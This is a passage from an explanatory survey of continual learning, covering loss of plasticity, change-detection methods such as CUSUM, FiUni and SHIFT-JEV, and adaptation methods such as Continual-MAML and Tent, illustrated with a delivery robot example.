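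The learner lost more accuracy with the larger memory. Ashrafee and colleagues suggest that a large store of outdated images reinforces outdated features, whereas a learner with a small store has forgotten more and adapts more readily. The learner with 500 images may also have lost less simply because it had less accuracy to lose, and the larger memory still gave the better result in every column. The clearest support for Ashrafee and colleagues' explanation comes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, on which one replay variant reached 63.1 per cent after two changes with 500 stored images and only 58.5 with 5,000.

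The unadapted learners also received no new labelled examples of the altered classes, so their drop in accuracy reflects both outdated images in memory and a lack of current ones. When Ashrafee and colleagues replaced the outdated images with new ones, the learner with 500 stored images reached 51.9 per cent after one change, well above the 34.4 per cent it scored when nothing had changed. Part of the gain must therefore come from renewed practice on old classes. The alteration was also severe, because they ran their main experiments with the strongest setting of a transformation that rearranges the image. They report that their method also restores accuracy on CLEAR-10, a set of photographs that changes naturally over time.

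These results complicate the usual meaning of forgetting. If the old dustbins have gone, the robot no longer needs to recognise them, but a test on stored images would still score it on how well it does. The makers need to test it on current images to tell whether it still recognises a dustbin.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also keep its old abilities but gradually get worse at learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained a network on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring it to tell two classes of photographs apart, and measured its accuracy on each task just after training on it. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear model. Forgetting cannot explain the decline, because they did not count performance on earlier tasks.

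Researchers linked a network's declining ability to learn new tasks to several changes inside it. Some units output zero for every input, so they receive no gradient and stop learning. Weights grow large, which makes each update relatively small. The units' outputs also become less varied. Reinitialising a few little-used units at a time kept the network able to learn. Ashrafee and colleagues describe a similar 2025 method, Self-Normalized Resets, which resets units identified as inactive.

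Protecting old tasks can also restrict learning. Hess and colleagues point out that some projection methods confine each new task to directions in weight space that earlier tasks did not use, so fewer directions remain after every task. The robot's makers might not notice either problem with only three districts. Most of the experiments in this section use between three and twenty tasks, so a method that performs well in them could still fail on a robot that keeps learning for years.

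## Detecting a change of task without being told

A robot that isn't told it has left the harbour has to infer the change from its data. One odd image is weak evidence, because the harbour produces odd images too. If the robot reacts to every odd image, it will raise many false alarms, and each one may lead it to set up storage for a task that doesn't exist or to abandon a model that still works. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms, but the robot will then keep acting as if it were in the harbour after it has reached the university. Statisticians therefore judge a detector by the average time between false alarms when nothing changes and the average delay between a change and the alarm.

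### CUSUM and the cost of certainty

A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It requires the probability density p₀ of the readings before the change and their density p₁ afterwards. After each reading x, it updates a sum S that starts at zero:

S ← max(0, S + log(p₁(x)/p₀(x))).

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test detects a change in the distribution of readings from p₀ to p₁. For each reading x, it adds log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) to a running sum S. The logarithm is positive when the reading is more probable under p₁ than under p₀. The test resets S to zero whenever it becomes negative and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Without the reset, a long period before the change could build up evidence against a change that later readings would have to outweigh.

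Suppose some measurement from the robot's images follows N(0,1) at the harbour and N(1,1) at the university. The log-likelihood ratio is then x − 0.5, so readings of 0.3, −0.4, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 give running sums of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.2, with negative sums reset to 0. At the university the sum rises by 0.5 per reading on average, which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. With a threshold of h = ln 1000 ≈ 6.91, the average delay is about 6.91/0.5 ≈ 14 readings. If the mean moves only to 0.2, the divergence is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 and the delay is about 345 readings. A shift one fifth as large takes 25 times as long to detect, because the divergence is proportional to the square of the shift.

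This estimate ignores the resets, which shorten the delay, and how far the sum overshoots the threshold, which lengthens it. A finer approximation still gives 14 readings for the larger shift but about 307 for the smaller one. A threshold of ln 1000 guarantees an average of at least 1,000 readings between false alarms, but the actual averages are about 6,400 for the detector of the larger shift and 63,000 for the detector of the smaller one. If the makers lower both thresholds until false alarms come every 1,000 readings on average, the delays fall to about 10 readings for the larger shift and 111 for the smaller.

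These figures assume independent readings, known distributions before and after the change, and a sum of zero when the change happens. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, under the first two assumptions, no detector with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay. But the makers rarely know the distribution after the change. If they build the detector for a shift of 1 and the mean moves to 0.2, each reading lowers the sum by 0.3 on average. An alarm then comes only by chance, after about 670 readings at the original threshold. Video readings also aren't independent, since one strange lorry can raise the sum in many consecutive frames.

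### What each signal can miss

Nobody can write down p₀ and p₁ for camera images, so practical detectors reduce each image or batch to a few numbers. These detectors miss any change that leaves those numbers the same.

Gaussian mixture replay, which Benedikt Pfülb and Alexander Gepperth proposed in 2021, models the inputs as a mixture of normal distributions. The mixture generates old examples for replay, and a fall in the likelihood of new inputs signals a change of task. But a change of task can also raise the likelihood. If the model is N(0,1), the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for data from N(0,1) and −1.04 for data with the same mean and half the standard deviation. Similarly, a robot's images in fog might all be close to an average grey, and a detector that responds only to falls in likelihood would miss the change.

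Functional regularisation, a 2020 method from Michalis Titsias and colleagues, detects a change from the model's predictions instead. These come from a Gaussian process and return to a default when an input is unlike the training data. A t-test on each new batch checks whether the predictions have moved closer to that default. The test can miss a new kind of input, such as a thin chain across the pavement, if the network maps it to familiar features. Testing every batch at the 1 per cent level also produces a false alarm about once every 100 batches.

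When correct answers arrive with the data, the learner can look for a change of task by monitoring its loss. The learner in *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (Sow, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps a model for the current task and a shared starting model that adapts quickly to new tasks. If the current model's loss on a new batch exceeds a threshold, the learner assumes the task has changed and starts again from the shared model. Continual-MAML, an earlier method, also uses a threshold on the loss. Some other methods wait for the loss to level off before consolidating what they have learned.

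Sow and colleagues use free energy to check whether new inputs lie outside the distribution of the pre-training tasks. The calculation takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the network's raw class scores. For example, scores of 8, 1 and 0 give 8.0, while scores of 1, 1 and 0 give 1.9. A low value marks the input as unfamiliar, so the check misses unfamiliar inputs that get a high score from the network.

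The table compares their loss threshold with CMAML++, an extension of Continual-MAML that compares successive losses. Precision is the percentage of alarms that are correct, and recall is the percentage of task switches that the method detects.

| Benchmark | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered-ImageNet (photographs) | Loss threshold | 96.6 | 99.3 |
| Tiered-ImageNet (photographs) | CMAML++ | 90.9 | 93.0 |
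| Synbols (printed characters) | Loss threshold | 91.8 | 99.4 |
| Synbols (printed characters) | CMAML++ | 87.1 | 93.9 |

In a Synbols stream with 1,000 task switches, the loss threshold would miss about 6 switches and raise about 89 false alarms. Sow and colleagues suggest that CMAML++ raises more false alarms because it compares successive losses, which can lead it to detect too many switches, especially when the loss is very high as a task first appears.

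They also analyse how much data the rule needs. Let M be the largest possible loss on one example, and let g be the gap in expected loss between a model from the wrong task and one adapted to the right task. Their guarantee requires more than 4(M/g)² log R examples per step, where R is the total number of steps. For 10,000 steps, this is about 147 examples if g is half of M and about 590 if g is a quarter of M. Halving the gap quadruples the requirement, the same square law as in CUSUM. Boundaries between similar tasks are therefore harder to find, even though similar tasks are easier to learn because one starting model suits them all.

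*COMPASS* (Flynn, 2026) monitors what users ask a language model about. The system converts each query into a vector and assigns it to a cluster of similar queries. It then compares recent cluster frequencies with a reference using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. Unlike KL divergence, it is symmetric and always finite. If two clusters had equal shares and now have 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is 0.10 with natural logarithms. When the divergence exceeds a threshold tuned for each language, the system updates the model for that language.

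Comparing cluster frequencies does not detect changes within a cluster. If tax questions keep their share of the queries but start to concern a new law, the divergence does not rise. The divergence can also be positive when nothing has changed. With 50 clusters and 500 recent queries, sampling noise alone produces a divergence of about 0.012 on average. Flynn computes the reference from a sample of expected use plus the extra training data that the system selected, and the system selects more from neglected clusters. The reference can therefore differ from real use from the start, and the threshold has to allow for this.

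### Why Permuted MNIST is an easy test

Papers on boundary detection often use Permuted MNIST, in which each task rearranges the pixels of handwritten digits in a new fixed order. Near-perfect detection on this benchmark is unsurprising, because the edge pixels of ordinary digits are almost always blank, and a new permutation puts pen strokes in those positions in nearly every image. One image can therefore provide far more evidence than a threshold such as ln 1000 requires. The change also happens in one step, between long stable periods.

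A gradual shift is harder to detect than an abrupt one. Suppose the mean of a reading rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 1,000 readings. A CUSUM detector built for a shift of 1 has a sum that tends to fall until the mean passes 0.5, halfway through the change. A detector that compares each window of 50 readings with the previous one does even worse. The means of neighbouring windows differ by only 0.05, while random variation in that difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the detector could miss the whole change without ever raising a justified alarm.

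Detection delay is also hard to define for a gradual shift, because the shift has no single moment from which to measure it. A more useful test would measure how much performance the learner loses before the alarm, at several speeds of change, with all detectors set to the same false-alarm rate. Almost any reasonable signal would detect the task changes in Permuted MNIST, so high accuracy there is only weak evidence that a detector can handle harder cases.

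### FiUni

*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one signal both to detect a change and to decide how to adapt. Its system, FiUni, fine-tunes a pre-trained language model on a stream of text datasets without task labels or marked boundaries. For each window of data, it estimates which directions in the model's weights matter most and compares them with directions stored from earlier data.

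FiUni passes a few examples from each window through the original pre-trained model and records, for each selected layer, the inputs a and the gradients g of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ approximate the layer's Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity that elastic weight consolidation also uses. FiUni keeps the r strongest directions of each average. If V and V′ hold these directions for two windows, their similarity is the sum of the squared entries of VᵀV′, divided by r. This equals 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular score 0.5. The final score averages this similarity over inputs, gradients and selected layers.

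FiUni then takes the highest similarity to any stored subspace and applies two thresholds, which were 0.65 and 0.85 in one trial.

| Highest similarity | Decision | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| At or above the upper threshold | Reuse | Continues training the matching component |
| Between the thresholds | Expand | Adds directions that the matching component lacks |
| Below the lower threshold | New | Allocates a new component from the current directions |

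Each component restricts updates to its own directions, so unrelated tasks interfere less. To reduce false alarms, FiUni reuses or allocates a component only when two consecutive windows support the same decision. It also waits 10 to 200 steps, depending on the settings, before repeating an expansion or allocation. These precautions add delay, and a second change soon after the first might not get a new component.

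With 32 examples per dataset, related datasets mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.9 and unrelated ones below 0.6. Three datasets about whether one sentence follows from another scored as similar, as did the Yelp and Amazon reviews. Even scores well below 0.6 can reflect a lot of shared structure, because two random sets of eight directions in a layer with 768 inputs would score about 0.01.

FiUni's decisions often differ from the human task labels. It expanded the existing component at the boundary between MNLI and CB, two of the sentence-inference datasets, and reused the Yelp component for the Amazon reviews. It also expanded a component within SST-2, a single dataset of film reviews. Its decisions depend on the earlier datasets in the stream as well. DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, caused several expansions when it came first in a short stream, but mostly reuse when it followed many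 other datasets. FiUni allocated a new component at some boundaries where the training loss had no sharp peak, such as from Amazon to Yahoo questions, so a loss threshold might have missed the change.

Han and colleagues do not count these differences as errors, because they define a latent task as a phase that the pre-trained model distinguishes from others. This definition is sensible if the aim is to share skills between Yelp and Amazon reviews. But under it almost any decision can count as correct, and they report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay. The main independent evidence is the model's final accuracy.

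With the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B, FiUni averaged 76.0 per cent on streams of 15 datasets, against 74.2 for the best competing method. Most of the competing methods were given the task boundaries. On TRACE, a more varied benchmark, FiUni scored 55.2 against 34.2. Results with the smaller T5-Large were mixed. FiUni averaged 68.3 per cent on the 15-dataset streams, below the 70.0 per cent of SpaRTA, which is given the boundaries. However, FiUni trained only 3.6 million parameters, compared with SpaRTA's 44.2 million.

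Han and colleagues did not run FiUni's components with the true task labels or with random decisions, so the accuracy figures do not show how much of the gain comes from detecting changes and how much from restricting updates to good directions. Detection requires an extra forward and backward pass.

### SHIFT-JEV

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the detection and false-alarm rates that FiUni lacks. It studies language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to send a customer's request to the right department. Software acts on the answers automatically, so confident errors are harmful. Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered 73 per cent of familiar questions correctly but only 18 per cent of banking requests with 77 options, while remaining confident.

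Each test stream contained 200 familiar items followed by 200 items in which a quarter, half or all came from a changed environment. There were four kinds of change: a new subject area, requests that none of the offered options covered, a label shift, and altered lists of options. Saeed and colleagues set every alarm level so that at most 5 per cent of simulated streams without a change would trigger an alarm. The table shows the percentage of streams in which the change was detected for Qwen3-0.6B when all the later items had changed, with the average delay in items in brackets.

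| Detector | New subject | Uncovered requests | Label shift | Altered options | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on highest probability | 98 (6) | 98 (11) | 0 | 34 (81) | 2 |
| CUSUM on entropy | 33 (19) | 0 | 0 | 9 (88) | 4 |
| CUSUM on distance from familiar inputs | 97 (12) | 98 (7) | 0 | 1 (90) | 6 |
| CUSUM on a learned risk score | 99 (6) | 100 (7) | 0 | 36 (57) | 7 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the risk score | 97 (13) | 100 (16) | 0 | 31 (90) | 3 |
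| Chi-squared test on predicted labels | 97 (10) | 94 (10) | 95 (37) | 70 (96) | 6 |

Only the chi-squared test detected label shifts. Each input still looked familiar and the model's confidence did not change, but the mix of answers did. The robot could apply the same test by counting how often it answers "blocked" in every 50 decisions. The count should be two or three at the harbour and about 15 around the university. A change in the count does not show whether the pavements have changed or the robot has started making mistakes, perhaps because of dirt on its lens.

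The results for the larger Qwen3-4B were similar. The chi-squared test found 99 per cent of label shifts, or 86 per cent when only half the later items had changed, but it raised false alarms in 5 of the 50 unchanged streams (10 per cent). That many false alarms would occur about one time in ten if the true rate were 5 per cent, so this is weak evidence of poor calibration. Saeed and colleagues recommend running this test together with CUSUM on distance from familiar inputs. The two tests together cover all four kinds of change, but Saeed and colleagues don't report their combined false-alarm rate, which could be as high as the sum of the two separate rates.

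Their CUSUM detectors subtract 0.5 from each standardised reading, as in the example with a shift of 1. A change that moves the signal by less than half a standard deviation therefore tends to lower the sum, which may partly explain why the detectors missed most altered lists of options.

### Abstaining after an alarm

SHIFT-JEV answers only when its risk score is below a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The threshold is meant to keep the error rate on answered items below a target, such as 10 per cent. The system tests candidate thresholds on labelled data, starting with the strictest and moving towards the most permissive. A threshold passes if a statistical upper limit on its error rate is below the target, and testing stops at the first failure. After an alarm, or when an input looks unfamiliar, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on familiar data and the other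 on two datasets that stand in for future shifts.

The guarantee applies only to data like those in the certification tests, so Saeed and colleagues checked what happened on other data. The table gives the results for a 10 per cent target, over nine changed environments and three training runs. They use "coverage" to mean the share of items answered, which differs from the earlier definition.

| Rule for answering | 0.6B: answered / errors | 0.6B: tests over target | 4B: answered / errors | 4B: tests over target |
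|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability above a certified threshold | 43.4% / 16.0% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% / 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Conformal set with exactly one option | 53.6% / 24.5% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% / 12.1% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, one threshold | 37.9% / 6.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% / 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% / 5.2% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% / 6.2% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold for every item | 32.8% / 5.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% / 3.8% | 2 of 27 |

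A conformal set is a list of options that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. This does not limit the errors among sets with a single option. The learned scores did much better on the smaller model. Detecting unfamiliar inputs contributed little, because the threshold for shifted data was rarely stricter than the ordinary one. Applying the stricter threshold to every item exceeded the target least often. Saeed and colleagues recommend this rule in practice, but they found it only when analysing the results afterwards and note that it needs confirmation on further shifts.

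They also compared how SHIFT-JEV and the simpler uncertainty rule, which never switches threshold, performed after a change. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the share of streams with more than 10 per cent errors fell with SHIFT-JEV from 98 to 44 per cent for the smaller model, but only from 100 to 84 per cent for the larger one. On a set of customer requests, the share rose from 20 to 38 per cent for the smaller model, even though it answered fewer items. The two systems also use different scores and different ordinary thresholds, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the alarm.

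With a target error rate of 5 per cent, SHIFT-JEV answered none of the shifted items on the smaller model and 1.4 per cent on the larger, because it was hard to certify a threshold. A threshold that leaves 60 answered items passes if there are no errors, since the upper limit on the error rate is then 3.8 per cent, but a single error raises the limit to 6.3 per cent and the threshold fails. Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, so that abstaining was the only right response. The larger model abstained on 72, 14 and 38 per cent of these items in its three training runs.

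### Updating only when it helps

When labelled data from a new environment arrive, SHIFT-JEV trains an updated model on them and on stored examples, then compares it with the current model on 80 held-out items. It keeps the update only if accuracy on earlier data falls by no more than five points and the updated model does significantly better at the 10 per cent level on a sign test, which counts the items that only one model gets right.

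The test sequence consisted of banking requests, a control stage with no change, financial tweets and general customer requests. On the smaller model, SHIFT-JEV reached an average accuracy of 70.5 per cent, against 68.1 for Learning without Forgetting and 66.7 for ordinary replay. In every run it accepted the three useful updates and rejected the one at the control stage. But most of the gain came from parts of the method other than the test for improvement. Removing that test lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while removing replay lowered it by 4.8.

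An earlier version updated the model only if its performance had got worse. It skipped the customer requests in every run because the old model did no worse on them than on familiar data, even though training could improve it by 17 to 26 points on the held-out items. Replacing the current test with the earlier one lowered performance by 4.6 points. An update can therefore help even when a change has done no harm, and an alarm alone doesn't indicate whether there was harm or whether an update would help.

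On the larger model, SHIFT-JEV finished with 79.9 per cent, behind all five competing methods, which scored between 80.3 and 81.2. It rejected the update for financial tweets in all three runs, although accuracy on the held-out items had risen by 2.5 to 7.5 points. Eighty held-out items are too few to confirm gains of this size. A net gain of six items, or 7.5 points, passes if the new model corrects 10 errors and makes 4 new ones (p = 0.09), but fails if it corrects 11 and makes 5 (p = 0.105).

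Certifying new thresholds after these updates was also unreliable. The larger model then answered 67 per cent of the customer requests with an error rate of 3.5 per cent, but neither model answered any banking requests. The smaller model had an error rate of 11.6 per cent even on familiar data, above the target. The labelled data for each stage arrived on schedule here, so the updates did not depend on an alarm. Saeed and colleagues tested detection and updating separately, so their results don't show how well the two would work together.

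### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

In the earlier example, the council let the robot drive on the verge, so only larger obstacles blocked its way. This is a pure concept shift, so the correct labels change but the distribution of images does not. Likelihoods, confidence scores, cluster frequencies and counts of predicted labels depend only on the images and the current model, so their distributions stay the same too. A detector that uses only these signals is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as if the rules had not changed. More images or a larger network cannot help it detect the change, even though the robot is now wrong 34 per cent of the time.

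Real concept shifts often change the inputs too. The council might put up new signs, or other robots might start using the verge. A detector that uses no labels can react to such changes, but its success then depends on them rather than on the change in the rule itself.

Labels can remove this limit, depending on how the detector uses them. FiUni's gradients depend on the labels, but in a two-way classifier, swapping the two labels changes only the sign and size of each example's gradient. FiUni's similarity score ignores the sign, so it could largely miss the swap, whereas the loss would rise immediately. Han and colleagues did not test such a case.

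Even a few late labels can be enough to detect a large change. Suppose the robot's error rate rises from 5 to 34 per cent. CUSUM, applied to a record of right and wrong decisions and again with a threshold of ln 1000, detects the change after an average of about 17 labelled decisions. If inspectors label one decision in 20 at random, the robot makes about 340 decisions before the alarm. Labels that arrive two days late delay the alarm by a further two days.

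Labels from the robot's own experience are less useful because they depend on what it does. If it goes ahead and hits an obstacle, it learns that the pavement was blocked, but if it stops, it may never find out that it could have passed. After the council's change, all the new errors are unnecessary stops, so the robot would get almost no evidence of them. The makers need to inspect a random sample of its stops, occasionally let it try going ahead where this is safe, or have it ask a human mentor.

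Rewards can reveal some of these errors without a label for each image, because unnecessary stops slow deliveries, but they are noisier evidence. If the change lengthens the average delivery by 0.2 standard deviations, the earlier calculation gives a detection delay of about 307 deliveries, even if the makers know the size of the slowdown in advance. A lower reward also doesn't show why deliveries slowed. The cause could be bad weather, a failing motor or a new rule, and only a new rule requires different answers to familiar images.

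## Adapting across boundaries

When the robot reaches the university, it has to learn about bicycles and green lanes without losing what it knows about quays. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption about what comes next. Some methods protect the robot's knowledge of the harbour, which is useful if it returns there or needs similar skills at the university. Others help it do well at the university sooner, and may therefore help in districts where it has never trained.

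### Protecting weights without task boundaries

At the end of each task, elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights matter, so it requires known task boundaries. Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, instead used the learner's loss to decide when to make this estimate. A low and steady loss suggests that the network has learned the current data, which makes it a good time to record the weights the network depends on.

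One method for continual learning tracks a sliding window of recent losses, five of them in one experiment. When the mean and variance of these losses both fall below fixed thresholds, it saves the current weights and estimates each weight's importance from how strongly a small change in it would alter the network's output. It then penalises changes to important weights, much as elastic weight consolidation does. It estimates importance again only after a peak, when the mean loss rises more than one standard deviation above the mean of the last plateau. If the plateau had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.014, a window with a mean of 0.22 would count as a peak. A false peak does little harm, because it only allows one more estimate of importance.

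The learner also keeps a buffer of up to 100 of the highest-loss examples so far. It trains on them alongside new data and uses them to estimate importance, since the last few examples in a stream may be unrepresentative.

In one test, a network learned to recognise actors by training on six episodes of a television comedy in order. Without the penalty, its accuracy began to fall after the third episode. With the penalty, accuracy kept rising and ended level with that of a network trained on the same data in random order. The penalty also reduced forgetting in a simulated drone that learned to avoid collisions in four corridors, one after another. But Aljundi and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes slowed adaptation, especially when the new data were more informative than the old.

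The method relies on the loss rising when something important changes, so it could fail when the change is gradual. If the robot keeps up with the fading light at dusk, its loss stays low and never peaks, so it never consolidates what it learns about the night. Meanwhile, the penalty keeps pulling its weights back towards their daytime values.

Bayesian gradient descent avoids the question of when to consolidate. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018), in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, represent each weight by a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The learner draws a weight θ = μ + σε, where ε follows N(0,1), and computes the gradient g of the loss at θ. Averaging over several draws, it updates both numbers:

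μ ← μ − ησ² E[g]

σ ← σ√(1 + (½σE[gε])²) − ½σ² E[gε]

Here η is a learning rate. The step in μ is proportional to σ², so a weight moves less for a given gradient when its uncertainty is lower. If σ falls from 0.06 to 0.006, the step shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

The quantity E[gε] is roughly σ times the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves upwards around a weight, moving the weight in either direction makes the network worse, so σ shrinks, which protects the weight. With σ at 0.06 and a curvature of 100, one update lowers σ to about 0.05. If the loss is flat, σ stays the same and the weight remains free to change in later tasks.

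On permuted digits with abrupt task changes, the method did about as well as two methods that knew the boundaries. Its average accuracy also stayed high when the tasks blended into one another. But on Split MNIST in the class-incremental setting, it scored 19.6 per cent, no better than a network with no protection. Its score rose to 46.3 per cent when each update trained only the output units for classes in the current batch, but ordinary gradient descent reached 52.7 per cent with the same change.

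The underlying idea is Bayes' rule. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, describes how the learner's belief about its weights after one task becomes its starting belief for the next:

p(θ | D₁, …, Dₘ) ∝ p(θ | D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁) p(Dₘ | θ).

If the calculations are exact, the result is the same wherever the data are divided, so the rule needs no task boundaries. But it treats old and new data as evidence about the same fixed θ. Suppose the robot starts with no opinion about green lanes and finds 1,000 of them open to robots. If the council then closes them all, the chance that a lane is closed, estimated by a Bayesian count, reaches one half only after another 1,000 observations. Zeno and colleagues' σ can grow where the loss curves downwards, but they prove that it always shrinks if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. The learner then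 becomes steadily harder to change, whether or not its earlier data still apply.

Both methods mainly preserve old tasks. In an unfamiliar district, they help only if the knowledge they protect happens to apply there.

### Adding and reusing parts

A learner can avoid conflicts between old and new rules by storing them in separate parts. In 2020 Soochan Lee and colleagues proposed a neural Dirichlet process mixture, which starts with one small network, called an expert, and adds more as needed. Each expert contains a classifier and a model of the inputs it has seen. For a new example (x, y), expert k's score is Nₖ pₖ(x) pₖ(y | x), where Nₖ is the number of examples already assigned to it. The score for a possible new expert is a fixed constant times a default probability.

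If the possible new expert scores highest, the example goes into a short-term memory, and the system trains a new expert once that memory is full. Because of the factor Nₖ, the system would assign an unusual image to an expert with 10,000 examples but not to one with 100. FiUni similarly chooses between reusing and adding components, though it compares directions in weight space.

During training, the label y can separate two tasks with identical images. The label is missing when the robot has to act, so the mixture has to identify the task from the input alone. If the harbour and the university had the same green lanes but different rules, the mixture could learn both rules and still have no way to select the right one.

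*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) presents AMSC, a method for selecting masks from earlier tasks that can help with a new one. All tasks share a network whose weights never change, and each task has its own mask that switches some of those weights off. When a new task begins, AMSC summarises the states, actions and rewards it encounters and compares this summary with those of earlier tasks. It standardises the similarity scores, then applies sparsemax, which turns them into mixing weights that add up to 1 and sets the lowest ones to exactly 0. If m old masks remain, the new mask receives a mixing weight of 1/(m + 1) and the old ones share the rest. AMSC repeats the selection as it gathers experience.

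If a new district had similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 to the robot's three old ones, AMSC would select only the first and split the weight equally between its mask and the new district's mask. The table shows how AMSC performed on three sets of tasks. The performance columns give the average during training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Tasks | Learning from scratch | AMSC | AMSC's forward transfer |
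|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (28 tasks) | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Grid navigation (16 tasks) | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Robot arm control (10 tasks) | 0.41 | 0.48 | −1.21 |

AMSC showed no forgetting because it never alters a finished mask. Its performance depended on the choice of old masks, falling to 0.35 on the decision trees and 0.36 on grid navigation when Nath and colleagues selected them at random.

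On the robot arm, AMSC did better on average than learning from scratch, but its forward transfer was negative. This can happen because forward transfer divides the gain on each task by the gap between the from-scratch score and a perfect score of 1. If learning from scratch scores 0.95 on an easy task and AMSC scores 0.80, forward transfer on that task is −0.15/0.05 = −3, which can outweigh several gains on harder tasks. A method that learned separate mixing weights for each layer of the network had a forward transfer of 0.12. Nath and colleagues conclude that finding a relevant policy and deciding how to combine it with others are separate problems.

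The formula suggests another weakness. AMSC compares similarities only with one another, so values of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.04 lead to the same selection as 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Once selection starts, at least half the weight goes to old masks, even if none is relevant. AMSC therefore relies on the next task resembling something in its library. It also needs the start of each task to be identified, and it still has to train in each new one.

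### Training a network to adapt

Meta-learning prepares a network for new tasks. MAML, which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains on many small tasks to find starting weights from which a few gradient steps give good performance on each. It assumes that the same kind of quick adjustment will work on later tasks.

*Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (Caccia, Rodríguez et al., 2020) introduced a harder test. A model trains on one set of tasks before deployment, then receives a stream that mixes those tasks with unfamiliar ones. Nothing marks the boundaries between tasks, and the correct answer to the same input can change. The score is the average accuracy of all predictions made during the stream, so a model can forget a rare task and still score well if it relearns the task quickly.

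Continual-MAML keeps two sets of weights. The slow weights are the shared starting point, and the fast weights are a copy adapted to the current task. At each step, the model predicts with its fast weights and then receives the correct answers. It also takes one gradient step from the slow weights on the same batch and measures the resulting loss. If the fast weights' loss exceeds this loss by less than a threshold γ, the model keeps training the fast weights. Otherwise it detects a task boundary, updates the slow weights using data from the task that just ended, and restarts the fast weights from them.

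With γ at 0.5, losses of 2.3 for the fast weights and 0.9 for the restarted ones would signal a new task. An unusually difficult batch would be less likely to do so, because it raises both losses. A threshold on the current loss alone cannot distinguish a new task from a difficult batch. The comparison favours the restarted weights because they are tested on the batch they have just trained on, so γ must be set to allow for this.

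The model also changes its slow weights more when its loss was high, so it saves new knowledge mainly from unfamiliar tasks. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Tasks last 50 steps on average in two of the streams and 10 in the others.

| Method | Characters, 50 steps | Characters, 10 steps | Photographs, 50 steps | Photographs, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no preparation | 59.6 | 27.5 | 44.5 | 22.7 |
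| MAML, fixed starting weights | 71.2 | 69.3 | 59.3 | 60.4 |
| Continual-MAML, restarting at every step | 74.8 | 72.8 | 66.7 | 59.7 |
| Continual-MAML with boundary detection | 86.3 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 53.4 |

Boundary detection helped most when tasks were longer, because the model could keep improving its fast weights. On photographs with short tasks, plain MAML did best. Boundary detection lowered average accuracy there, and the results varied widely between runs.

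The character stream included a concept shift, in which the images stayed the same but the model sometimes had to name the font instead of the character. With the longer tasks, MAML scored 37.9 per cent on fonts, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while the full Continual-MAML scored 72.0 per cent. To do well on a task this different, the model had to change its starting weights as well as adapt from them.

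Even a perfect version would make its first prediction after each switch with the wrong weights, which affects about one step in 50 with the longer tasks and one in 10 with the shorter ones. Many more steps would be affected if the answers came late. For example, if each answer took 20 steps to arrive and tasks lasted 10, the model would usually be adapting to a task that had already ended.

### Adapting without labels

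The robot's camera supplies images all day, but hardly anyone tells the robot whether its decisions were right. Test-time adaptation updates a network during use by learning from unlabelled inputs like these. Tent, a method Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, adjusts the network to reduce the entropy of its predictions. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to answer i. Lower entropy means greater confidence. For example, the entropy is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1. To limit the damage these updates can do, Tent changes only the scaling and shifting of signals in the network's normalisation layers.

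Suppose the robot answers "blocked" when a raw score z is positive and "clear" when it is negative. The probability of "blocked" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the derivative of the entropy with respect to z is −z p(1 − p). A step that reduces entropy therefore pushes every positive score up and every negative score down, whether or not the answer was right.

This can still repair a mild shift. On a day without fog, blocked stretches score +2 and clear ones −2, the two are equally common, and adaptation can only add the same constant to every score. Light fog lowers all scores by 1, to +1 and −3. The average push is then (0.197 − 0.136)/2 = 0.031, which is upwards because the less certain answers, those at +1, are pushed harder. Those answers are still correct, so repeated steps bring the scores back to +2 and −2.

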